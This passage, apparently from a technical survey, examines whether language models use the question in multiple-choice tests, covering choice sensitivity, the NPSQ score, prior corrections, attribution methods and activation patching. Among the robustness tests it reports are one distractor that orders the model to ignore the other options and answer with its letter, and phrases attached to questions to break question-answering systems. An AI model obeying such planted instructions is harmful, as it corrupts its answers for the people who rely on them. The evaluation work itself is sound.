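Random swapping is harder to interpret in multiple choice, where there is usually no neutral answer. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes a check that pairs each question with the options of another item, on the grounds that a model that uses the question should fall to chance. A score at chance would suggest that the model isn't answering from the options alone, but a score above chance wouldn't prove that it does so when the question and options match. Ana, who looks for clues in the options only when she has no usable question, would start looking once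 she noticed that none of the options fits. This is why a contrast set gives every new question a correct answer among the options.

### Shortcuts that need both parts

A low choices-only score can mislead as well. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that a dataset can have trivial shortcuts that no partial-input test will find. They describe a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Every combination of two code words stands for one label:

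| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Implied | Neutral | Contradicted |
| C | Contradicted | Implied | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradicted | Implied |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so one code word alone is no help in predicting the label. A model given both code words can look up the answer and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

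Feng and colleagues also looked for such shortcuts in the real SNLI. A classifier based on BERT scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise. The increase equals 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of those items, the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera, and the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying. With the word "camera" added, the classifier correctly answered that the premise contradicts the hypothesis. They regard the word as useless to a human reader. That is debatable here, since people tend to smile for cameras, but a model that answers this way clearly hasn't used most of the premise.

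The same thing can happen in multiple choice. Suppose the apple core item ended with "The object that will decay fastest is an". Only "apple core" fits the grammar, so a model could answer correctly from the last word of the question. A choices-only prompt removes that word, so the item could pass a filter that deletes whatever models can answer from the options. A model that used the clue would be reading one word of the question, so it would not be ignoring the question.

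Elazar and colleagues point out a similar gap in their own test. A model that judges inference by counting the words two sentences share could get a nearly perfect attentiveness score, because random sentences share few words. In a contrast set, a model could likewise get the item right by connecting "moisture" with "rain", without understanding the question. Swapping the question can show that a model's answer depends on it, but that dependence may come from a single associated word.

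## How far the question shifts the probability of an answer

A question can have a large effect on a model's probabilities without changing its answer, and replacing the question to see whether the answer changes can miss this effect. From the options alone, a model might give the apple core a probability of 0.4 and each container 0.2. With the question, which is about decay, it might give the apple core 0.95. It picks the apple core both times, but the question more than doubles that option's probability. Cho and colleagues measure this effect by comparing each option's probability with and without the question.

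### Splitting an option's score

Let Q be the question, C the options as the prompt presents them, and x one option. If the option's score is its log-probability, it splits into two parts:

log P(x | Q, C) = log P(x | C) + [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)]

The first term is the *choice-driven* part, which is the score the option gets when an empty string replaces the question. The bracket is the *question-driven* part, which is whatever remains. Here is an invented item with both parts worked out in natural logarithms:

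| Option | P without the question | P with the question | Choice-driven part | Question-driven part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.51 | +0.15 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.25 | −2.30 | +0.92 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.03 | −1.90 | −1.61 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.02 | −1.90 | −2.01 |

The model answers A. To see whether this is due more to the options or to the question, Cho and colleagues take the top two options under the full prompt, A and B, and split the gap between them:

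- Full gap: log(0.70 / 0.25) = 1.03
- Choice-driven gap: log(0.60 / 0.10) = 1.79
- Question-driven gap: 1.03 − 1.79 = −0.76

The choice-driven gap is larger, so the item counts as choice sensitive. A model's *choice sensitivity* is the share of such items. Since the two gaps add up to the full gap, an item is choice sensitive whenever the options account for more than half of the winning answer's lead.

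This differs from the share of items that the model would answer the same way without the question. For example, adding the question might increase the apple core's lead over the next option from log(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.69 to log(0.95 / 0.02) = 3.86. The options account for less than a fifth of the final lead, so the item counts as question-driven, even though the model would choose the same answer without the question. A choice-sensitive item doesn't prove that the model relies on the options, and only swapping the question can test whether it does.

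### How often the options account for more

In the experiments, choice sensitivity was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 when the prompt contained the options and 0.5 to 0.6 in the cloze format. The two ranges measure somewhat different things, because removing the question from a cloze prompt leaves little more than the word "Answer:". The choice-driven part then mostly reflects how common each option is as a piece of English.

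Cho and colleagues also found lower choice sensitivity in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. Correcting for length and adding solved examples didn't reliably reduce it.

Some older figures show uneven trends. *ANPMI* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025), an earlier form of the same work, compared eight models on eight benchmarks, using each option's probability with no prompt as the baseline. In the OPT family, increasing model size from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters lowered the share of choice-driven items from 33.9% to 20.7% on SciQ, a set of science questions, but only from 72.1% to 68.0% on HellaSwag. On MMLU the share fell from 96.4% to 13.3% at 2.7 billion parameters, then rose to 29.6% at 6.7 billion. Gemma-7B, which was trained to follow instructions, had a higher share than OPT-6.7B on six of the eight benchmarks. The models differ in too many ways to isolate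 the effect of that training, but it clearly doesn't guarantee a low share.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, the later version of the work also separates correct answers from wrong ones. The last column adds up the two choice-driven columns:

| Format | Correct, question-driven | Correct, choice-driven | Wrong, question-driven | Wrong, choice-driven | Choice sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
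| Cloze | 28.19% | 16.39% | 19.78% | 35.64% | 52.0% |
| Letter | 53.75% | 14.08% | 22.62% | 9.55% | 23.6% |
| Hybrid | 48.70% | 13.24% | 26.94% | 11.12% | 24.4% |

With answer letters, 14.08 / (53.75 + 14.08) = 21% of the correct answers were choice-driven by this definition. The table also includes question-driven answers that were wrong, which made up 22.62% of all items in the letter format. The question can therefore greatly change the probability of an answer without the model having understood the question.

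Cho and colleagues conclude that the choice-driven part helps the model in the letter and hybrid formats, because more of the choice-driven answers there were right than wrong. But most of the model's answers in those formats were right overall. In the letter format, the model did better on question-driven items (70% correct) than on choice-driven ones (60%). An accuracy of 60% is still far above chance, so the options often favored the correct answer.

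They also found a correlation of −0.36 between accuracy and choice sensitivity on HellaSwag, which they call weak or negligible, partly because most of the points lie outside the 95% confidence band around the fitted line. But that band shows uncertainty about the line's position, not the expected scatter of the points, so many points can fall outside it even when the relationship is strong.

### Scoring the shift alone

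Cho and colleagues go on to propose a score meant to remove the influence of the options. They call it the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ:

NPSQ(x) = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

The numerator is the question-driven part. The denominator is the largest value that the numerator could have, since a log-probability can't rise above zero. Dividing each term by the denominator gives a simpler form:

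NPSQ(x) = 1 − log P(x | Q, C) / log P(x | C)

If the question doesn't change an option's probability, the ratio is 1 and NPSQ is 0. If the question makes the option certain, NPSQ is 1. NPSQ has no lower limit, because a question can make an option arbitrarily unlikely. The evaluator takes the option with the highest NPSQ as the model's choice.

For the invented item, the scores are:

- A: 1 − log 0.70 / log 0.60 = 0.302
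- B: 1 − log 0.25 / log 0.10 = 0.398
- C: 1 − log 0.03 / log 0.15 = −0.848
- D: 1 − log 0.02 / log 0.15 = −1.062

NPSQ therefore ranks B first, although the model assigns A almost three times the probability of B. This corrects the model's response if B is the gold answer, but makes a correct response wrong if A is. In both cases, the ranking changes because A was already likely given the options without the question.

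The division in NPSQ makes the penalty smaller. Suppose C and D keep their probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, leaving 0.95 for A and B. Under NPSQ, A ranks first once its probability exceeds about 0.72. If the evaluator subtracted the log-probability without the question but didn't divide, A would need a probability above 0.81.

Bayes' rule helps explain what NPSQ leaves out. For a perfectly consistent reasoner, the probabilities without the question are prior beliefs, and the question is new evidence. In the invented item, the prior odds favor A over B by 6 to 1, and the evidence favors B by about 2.1 to 1. Combining them gives the model's odds with the full prompt, 2.8 to 1 for A, so such a reasoner should answer A. Ranking the options by the evidence alone identifies the option that the question supports most.

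Whether it is fair to discard the prior depends on where the prior came from. If the model favors option A because it is the longest, discarding the prior removes a shortcut. But a model can also favor the right option because it has learned the subject and correctly inferred what the item asks. The actual question then adds little information, so NPSQ scores this model lower than one that could not identify the answer without the question.

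The score is also unstable for options that are nearly certain in advance. Suppose one option has a probability of 0.95 without the question and 0.94 with it, while another rises from 0.01 to 0.02. Their NPSQ values are −0.21 and 0.15, so NPSQ would pick the second option, even though its probability is only 0.02 and both probabilities changed by just one percentage point.

In their conference slides, Cho and colleagues point out that NPSQ has zero choice sensitivity, because it is zero for every option when the question is missing. This follows from how NPSQ is defined and isn't a finding about any model, since any score minus its own value without the question has the same property. If a model ignored questions completely, NPSQ would be zero for every option in every item and would still have zero choice sensitivity.

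### Adding an absurd option

To compare NPSQ with ordinary scoring, Cho and colleagues replaced one distractor in each item with an option that no human reader would pick. They wrote four such options, each aimed at a particular format or scoring rule. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of predictions that moved to the absurd option was:

| Replacement option | Format and usual score | Benchmark | Usual score | NPSQ |
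|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, everyone." | Cloze, raw log-probability | HellaSwag | 93.19% | Under 0.17% |
| A longer greeting to an audience | Cloze, corrected for length | ARC-Challenge | 41.30% | Under 0.17% |
| An order to ignore the other options and answer with its letter | Letter, log-probability | MMLU | 27.47% | 10.13% |
| A claim to be the answer that best fits the question | Hybrid, raw log-probability | MMLU | 24.69% | 5.72% |

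Using "Hello, everyone." as one of the endings reduced accuracy on HellaSwag by about 54 points. The drop mostly reflects the bias of cloze scoring towards short, common texts. The model could still have used the description to rank the other three endings. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the model used the question, though it is good evidence against raw log-probability as a scoring rule.

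NPSQ doesn't rank the greeting highly because the greeting was already likely without the question, and an unrelated question doesn't make it more likely. But none of the four options was designed to exploit NPSQ. An option that copied a long phrase from the question might rank highly even if it made no sense as an answer. Language models tend to repeat text, so the phrase would be unlikely without the question and much more likely with it.

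NPSQ was less stable when the prompt listed the options, because changing one option then changes the probabilities of the others. Mistral-7B's accuracy under NPSQ dropped noticeably in the letter and hybrid formats.

On the original items, NPSQ gave higher accuracy than the usual scores in the cloze format and slightly lower accuracy in the other two formats. It also changed the ranking of the three models that Cho and colleagues compared. They suggest that some models that seemed strong may not consistently understand the questions. The invented item shows another possible reason for the change in ranking. A model can lose points under NPSQ because it already gives the right answer a high probability before it sees the question.

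### Earlier corrections for likely options

NPSQ is one of a family of scores that correct for how likely an option was beforehand. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a problem with wording through an item that asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The gold answer is "Whirlpool bath". In the cloze format, a language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which is just as good an answer but isn't an option. The rarer wording of the gold answer then lowers its score.

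Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by the probability it has after a short cue such as "? the answer is:". In logarithms, this is the numerator of NPSQ, except that the prompt doesn't list the options. On many benchmarks it worked well, but there were exceptions. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy was:

| Benchmark | Prior probability alone | Raw probability | Corrected for length | Divided by the prior |
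|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.6% | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The first column shows the accuracy of the prior alone, that is, of picking whichever option is likeliest after the cue, without the question. Removing the prior helped in the top three rows, where it was misleading and scored below chance, but hurt in the bottom two, where it scored well above chance. Holtzman and colleagues found that many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases and that many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange in themselves. One exception to the pattern is COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options per item, where the prior alone scored 56.0% but dividing by it still gave the best result.

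As in the two readings of the invented item, a prior can hide the model's knowledge or be part of it, and the same correction removes the prior in both cases. In the *ANPMI* experiments, Mistral-7B with no prompt picked the right solution 71.65% of the time on PiQA, a two-option test of physical common sense. Sensible descriptions of physical actions may be more likely as text than silly ones.

A narrower correction removes a model's preference for certain letters, but not its preference for certain wording. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and traced their sensitivity to the order of the options mainly to letter preferences. Their method, PriDe, moves the option texts between letters in a small sample of items to estimate how much probability the model gives each letter regardless of its text. It then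 uses that estimate to correct the model's predictions on the remaining items.

A corrected score is also no longer a probability. Qian and colleagues note that dividing by the prior can give a value above 1. For option B in the invented item, the result is 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5. The score is still useful for ranking options, but an evaluator can't read it as the model's confidence.

### What to put in place of the question

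All of these scores depend on the prompt that supplies the baseline. Holtzman and colleagues added their short cue because GPT-2's and GPT-3's estimates of an option's probability varied wildly when no text came before the option. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) abandons a neutral prompt that didn't list the options, on the grounds that a model's preferences among options depend on the list and its length. The paper's three scoring rules picked the same option only 58.0% of the time in one comparison and 63.4% in another.

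NPSQ avoids that problem in the letter and hybrid formats by keeping the list of options. But a list of options under an empty question is still an unusual input, and the model's reaction to the missing question becomes part of the baseline. The input is even more unusual with solved examples, because Cho and colleagues leave the questions in the examples and delete only the final one, so the last item doesn't match the examples.

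The effect on NPSQ can be large. Suppose the model in the invented item reacts to the missing question by giving half its probability to something other than the four letters, such as a request for the question. A then has a baseline of 0.30 instead of 0.60, and B has 0.05 instead of 0.10. With the full prompt nothing has changed, but the scores become:

- A: 1 − log 0.70 / log 0.30 = 0.704
- B: 1 − log 0.25 / log 0.05 = 0.537

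A now ranks first. The model's relative preferences among the options haven't changed, so the new ranking comes only from how the model handles a defective prompt. An evaluator can prevent this by rescaling the four probabilities to add up to 1. Choice sensitivity doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the ratio of two options' probabilities, which stays the same when both are halved.

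### Training a model on the missing input

Another way to deal with an unusual input is to train a model on it until it is no longer unusual. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, do this to measure how much information an input contains that a given type of model can use. They train one copy of a model on complete inputs and another on empty ones. For an item with input x and correct label y, the *pointwise usable information* is

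PVI(x → y) = log₂ P(y | x, first copy) − log₂ P(y | empty input, second copy)

The unit is the bit, and one bit means that the input doubled the probability of the correct label. The second copy learns how common each label is, so its baseline is a guess based on those frequencies. The value is negative if the input made the correct label less likely, which can happen when an item is mislabeled.

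The method can also measure how much each part of an input contributes. For SNLI items where the premise contradicts the hypothesis, the two sentences together gave the language model BERT an average of 1.309 bits of information about the label. The hypothesis alone gave 0.585 bits, so adding the premise contributed another 0.724. The premise alone gave almost nothing (−0.016 bits), so it is useful only in combination with the hypothesis.

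For a multiple-choice test, the matching comparison is between one copy of the model trained on the options alone, with a constant value in place of the question, and another trained on the question and options together. This measures only the usable information that the question adds to the options. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies this conditional form of usable information to a model's internal representations.

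However, the result describes a dataset and a type of model. A trained copy may learn clues that a prompted model would never use, as the classifiers trained on options alone did. NPSQ and choice sensitivity have a less natural baseline, but they describe the model under test and require no training.

All of these measures subtract the score without the question from the score with it, and attribute the whole difference to the question. That is reasonable if the question and the options make separate contributions that add up, but often they don't. In Feng and colleagues' dataset of paired code words, an evaluator who deleted either the premise or the hypothesis would give all the credit to the deleted part. Shapley values deal with this by averaging each part's contribution over the orders in which the parts could be added.

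## Dividing credit between the words of the question and the options

Deleting the question measures what it adds when the model already has the options. Attribution tries to divide the credit for an answer among all the parts of the prompt. In the apple core item, some of the credit for the model's preference for D might go to "decay" in the question and some to "apple core" in the options. An evaluator could then add up the credit for the question and for the options and compare the totals. The result depends on which output the evaluator chooses to explain, what replaces missing text, and how the method handles effects that require both the question and the options.

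### Integrated gradients

A language model turns each token of its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Each number has a *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. A simple attribution method, gradient × input, multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for each token.

This method fails when the output has leveled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, if a model is certain of its answer, a small change to the word "decay" may have no effect.

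Their solution, *integrated gradients*, compares the real input x with a baseline x′ that represents missing information, such as embeddings made up entirely of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way. The credit for the number xᵢ is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, x goes from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 on the first half of that path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so x gets a credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

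The credits add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, evaluators approximate the integral by adding up gradients at 20 to 300 points, and they can check the approximation by comparing the sum of the credits with F(x) − F(x′).

For a multiple-choice prompt, the evaluator adds up the credits within each token, and then within each part of the prompt:

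question credit + option credit + credit for everything else = F(full prompt) − F(baseline)

"Everything else" includes the instructions and the word "Answer:". The question's share is its credit divided by the total. Credits can be negative, so this share can fall below 0 or exceed 1. Credits go to input tokens, so information from the question counts toward the question's credit even when it reaches the answer through the hidden states of the options.

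### Explaining a choice between two options

We could explain the logit of the letter D. A *logit* is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting all the scores into probabilities. But some parts of the prompt, probably including the word "Answer:", raise the logits of all four letters. Such a part would get credit for D even if it raised the logit of A just as much.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, illustrate the problem with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient × input gives the most credit to the last word, "from", which explains why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing" but not why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". When Yin and Neubig attributed the difference between the two words' scores, "dog" got credit for the preference for "barking". When they compared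 "barking" with "walking", the credit went to "stop".

They also tested sentences in which a known word determines the grammar. For example, "teenagers" requires "themselves" rather than "herself". Attributing the difference between two outputs generally identified the known word better than attributing a single output, which didn't always beat random scores. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) also attributes the difference between two outputs, but with another method.

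In the letter format, the natural output is therefore the difference between two letters' logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

logit(D) − logit(A) = log [P(D) / P(A)]

Cho and colleagues split this lead to calculate choice sensitivity. Text that raises both letters' scores equally gets no credit. With four options, the evaluator has to choose which letter to compare with the winner. This is usually the runner-up, but choosing another letter can change the credits.

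### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are parts of the prompt, and v is the output when only certain parts are present. The method adds the parts one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. With the question Q and the options C as the only players, there are two orders, so the question's credit is

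½ [v(Q) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(Q, C) − v(C)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding the question to an empty prompt. The second is the effect of adding it when the options are already there. This is also the drop in the output when the evaluator deletes the question from the full prompt. Shapley credits add up to the total change in the output, but the effects of deleting each part separately may not.

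The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of parts, so evaluators usually sample them. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, divided a short prompt into 49 pieces and sampled 1,000 orders, which required about 50,000 model runs per prompt.

### When the answer needs both parts

Suppose the output is the product of a question signal q and an option signal c:

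F = q × c

Both signals are 1 in the full prompt and 0 in the baseline. Deleting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each appears to be responsible for all of it. With integrated gradients, both signals equal α along the path from 0 to 1. The gradient for q is c, so it averages ½. With Shapley values, each signal adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its average is also ½.

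| Method | Question | Options | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one part from the full prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Add one part to the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Splitting the credit equally between the two signals is a convention. The output occurs only when both are present, and nothing about the model determines which should get the credit.

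Multiple-choice answers depend heavily on matches of this kind. Without the text of the options, a question about decay gives no reason to prefer D to A. When Balepur and colleagues gave models a question and four option letters without their text, accuracy was close to the majority-class baseline. So v(Q) is roughly equal to v(nothing), and the question gets credit for only half of what it adds to the options.

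In the example from the previous section, the question increased the apple core's lead over the next option from 0.69 to 3.86. If we assume that the model has no preference when the option texts are missing, the credits are:

| Rule | Question | Options | Question's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the options, then the question | 3.17 | 0.69 | 82% |
| Add the question, then the options | 0 | 3.86 | 0% |
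| Average of the two orders (Shapley) | 1.58 | 2.28 | 41% |

The first row shows the split that choice sensitivity is based on. All three rows describe the same model and the same answer. The question's Shapley share of 41% is close to the maximum, since under these assumptions it can't exceed 50% unless the options alone favor the other answer. A share below half therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the options matter more than the question.

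Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two signals. The signals are 1 and 3 in the real input, and both are 0 in the baseline. On the straight path between baseline and input, the first signal is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each signal half. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these results as somewhat subjective.

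The split also depends on the number of pieces. If the match needs both "apple" and "core", the output is a product of three signals, and both methods give each a third of the credit. The question's share falls from a half to a third only because the option has two words.

Mohammadi measured how much grouping can matter. He asked models to choose between two flights and calculated the share of credit that went to the prices and travel times, ignoring whether each credit was positive or negative. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share was 19.1% when every word was a separate player. It rose to 64.7% when he kept the two prices and two travel times separate but combined all the other words into one player.

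### Older systems for answering questions

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used integrated gradients to find out which question words affected the answers of three systems. One answered questions about images, one about tables and one about passages of text. For the first two, they kept the image or table and used an empty question as the baseline, so the credits measure what the question adds to the image or table.

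One question about an image asked how symmetrical the white bricks were on either side of a building. The system correctly answered "very", but most of the credit went to a few words such as "how" and "bricks". It gave the same answer when asked how *spherical* the bricks were.

To measure this behavior across the dataset, Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often they received the most credit in a question. They then kept only the top-ranked words in the questions and measured accuracy again. With only the word "color" left, the image system kept more than half of its original 61.1% accuracy. But it kept 44.3% of that accuracy even with no words, so most of the remaining accuracy didn't come from "color".

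They take the result with empty questions as evidence that the system relied largely on the image. Some of that accuracy could also come from giving common answers regardless of the image. Testing this would require removing the image too.

The table system had an accuracy of 33.5%, and it kept more than half of that when the only question words it could use were five terms: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker for words that match the table. It still received some information about which columns matched the question. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, it picked the first row, which was correct only because the table was sorted by rank. Its accuracy fell to 23% on a version of the benchmark with altered tables, used to test for reliance on row order.

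Mudrakarta and colleagues also used the credits to design attacks. They added phrases such as "in not many words", which don't change what the question asks but contain words that often got high credit. For comparison, they added phrases made of low-credit words, such as "tell me". The table below shows accuracy when several phrases of each kind are combined:

| System | Original question | High-credit phrases | Low-credit phrases |
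|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

Every added phrase lowered accuracy somewhat, but the high-credit ones lowered it far more. In another attack on the image system, the researchers replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun that usually got little credit, such as "tweet". The system still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

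Existing attacks on the text system add a misleading sentence to the passage. These attacks succeeded 37% of the time when the sentence left out a high-credit noun or adjective from the question, and 60% of the time when it included them all. In all three systems, the credits therefore helped predict which changes would affect the answer. The attacks show that the systems often depended on the wrong words. They don't show that the systems ignored the question, since the phrase "in not many words" wouldn't affect a system that did.

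Halbe (2020), in *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights*, tried similar attacks on two systems that answer questions from blind people about their photographs. One scored 53% normally and 35.4% with empty questions. The strongest attack lowered its accuracy to 38.2% and made it call 97% of questions unanswerable. Many questions in this dataset are unanswerable, so a system can score well above zero by giving that answer every time.

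All these systems predate today's large language models, and they didn't choose from a list of options written for each question. The image system that Mudrakarta and colleagues tested, for example, chose among the same 3,000 common answers for every question. These results are evidence that attribution can expose weaknesses, but they don't measure how much a model relies on the question compared with the options.

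### Attribution for current language models

Nobody appears to have published a division of credit between the question and the options for current language models on ordinary text-only tests, though several studies come close.

*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient × input to 239 language models, using 1,200 items from benchmarks including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Its purpose was to compare models, and it gave credit only to the words of the question, treating the options as the outputs to be explained. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) calculated Shapley values on MMLU items, but for adjectives that the researchers had added to the prompt.

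Mohammadi's prompts do have options, but they ask which of two products the model prefers and have no correct answer. With the model Muse Glimmer, the prices and travel times in one flight prompt got only 11.2% of the credit. The final "B" in the instruction to answer with A or B got more credit than any single price or travel time.

This doesn't mean that the models ignored the prices. Mohammadi tested ten prompts in which one flight was better on price or travel time and no worse on the other. All four models gave the better flight a probability above 0.9 every time. In the prompt where the prices and times got 11.2% of the credit, deleting any one of them changed the score several times as much as its Shapley value suggests. Shapley values average over many prompts with most of the words missing, and a price means little without the words around it. Words in a test question could get low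 credit for the same reason.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, do compare the question with the options, but in tests about videos. They calculated Shapley values for video frames and individual words, using the logit of the gold answer's letter as the output. They also hid each part in turn and measured accuracy. For the model LLaVA-Video on 50 items from the benchmark EgoSchema, where it normally scored 72%, the results were:

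| Part | Share of total credit | Share of average credit per frame or word | Change in accuracy when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 15% | 16% | −26 points |
| Question | 15% | 36% | +4 points |
| Options | 70% | 48% | −58 points |

The question and the video got the same share of the total credit, but hiding the video did much more harm. The 4-point gain from hiding the question amounts to only two items, so it may well be noise. The options in EgoSchema are whole sentences, which helps explain why their lead over the question is much smaller when credit is measured per word.

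Pollard and Wray also ignore the sign of each credit when they calculate these shares, so influences that cancel each other out still count. Different options often favor different answers, so ignoring the signs may increase the options' share. And because the output is a single logit, some of the credit may reflect effects on all the letters. The question's low share is consistent with the small effect of hiding it, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the model relies on the options.

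### What to use as the baseline

Attribution explains the difference between an input and its baseline, so changing the baseline can change how the credit is divided. If the baseline empties both the question and the options, the credits divide the model's whole preference between them. If the baseline empties only the question, the options get no credit under integrated gradients, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for each of their numbers. In the apple core example, the question would then get 3.17 and the options 0. NPSQ uses the same comparison, but attribution also divides the result among the question's words.

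Mudrakarta and colleagues left out items for which the image system gave the same answer to the empty question, because they considered the credits uninformative in those cases. In multiple choice, this rule would remove the items that a model answers the same way from the options alone, the items most relevant to reliance on the options. The rule also seems unnecessary if the evaluator attributes the change in score, which can be large even when the answer stays the same.

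An evaluator also has to decide how to represent an empty question. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zero embeddings for text because unimportant words tend to have small embeddings, although no real text has embeddings of zero. Other options are padding tokens, underscores and random words. When Mohammadi replaced underscores with nothing or with random tokens, or measured the output on another scale, the median share for prices and travel times stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%. These choices changed the share much less than regrouping the words did, but he ran the check on only one model.

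Even with a reasonable baseline, integrated gradients may test the model on unrealistic inputs. Halfway along the path from the baseline to the real input, every embedding is a blend of a word and a blank, which the model never saw in training. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that this makes integrated gradients work poorly for large language models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer models, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tested. The two papers judged the method by different standards, so an evaluator can't assume it will work well on multiple-choice prompts.

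Another baseline could be a different question with the same options, as in a contrast set. For the apple core item, the baseline could ask which object is most likely to shatter. The credits would then explain why the model prefers the apple core for one question and the glass bottle for the other. Both ends of the path would be ordinary prompts, but the points between them would still be unnatural. The evaluator would also have to match up questions of different lengths.

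### Credit and understanding

A question can get a lot of credit even when the model doesn't understand it. In Pollard and Wray's experiment with the older model FrozenBiLM, the question got 33% of the credit on EgoSchema, but the model scored 20%, no better than chance. Credit can also come from a shortcut that needs both the question and the options, such as the association between "moisture" and "rain". Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address the interactions between inputs or the logic that a model uses.

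Low total credit can be just as misleading. Suppose a question asks which of aluminum, copper, plastic and water is least likely to let electricity flow, and the output being explained is plastic's score minus copper's. "Electricity" might contribute −2 because it is associated with copper, and "least" might contribute +2.5 because it reverses the question. The question's total would be only 0.5, even though the model had used both words correctly. Since "least" has a large individual credit, a direct test is to replace it with "most" and see whether the model switches to copper.

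## Tracing the question's influence inside the model

Attribution estimates how much each word of a question contributes to the answer, but it doesn't show how that influence reaches the answer letter. Researchers trace this by changing a model's hidden states while it runs, mainly through *activation patching*. They run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If a state copied from a run that ends in B makes another run switch from A to B, that state carries something that decides between the two letters.

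Researchers have used this method to study how models produce the correct letter in multiple-choice tests, but no published study seems to have used it to test whether the letter depends on the question. The existing results still show where in the model to look for that dependence and how such a test could go wrong.

### From a preferred option to a letter

A model that has identified the apple core as the fastest to decay still has to connect it to the letter D. Researchers call this step *symbol binding*, and small models can fail at it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about chance, when it had to give the letter, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% with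 letters and 65% with option text.

They then studied how the large version finds the correct letter, using six MMLU topics on which it does well. Each layer of a language model contains several *attention heads*, which run in parallel and can each pick up different information from earlier tokens. Chinchilla 70B has 5,120 heads in total. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head, and each of the processing blocks that follow the heads, directly raises the score of the correct letter. Only 32 heads and 13 blocks accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Some of these heads attend from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the correct option and copy that letter to the output. These copying heads depend on an earlier head, in layer 24, which brings information from the text of the correct option to the last token.

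Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied three smaller models by patching between two versions of the same item that had the correct answer in different positions. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the last token's hidden state changed the predicted letter only when it came from layer 24 or later.

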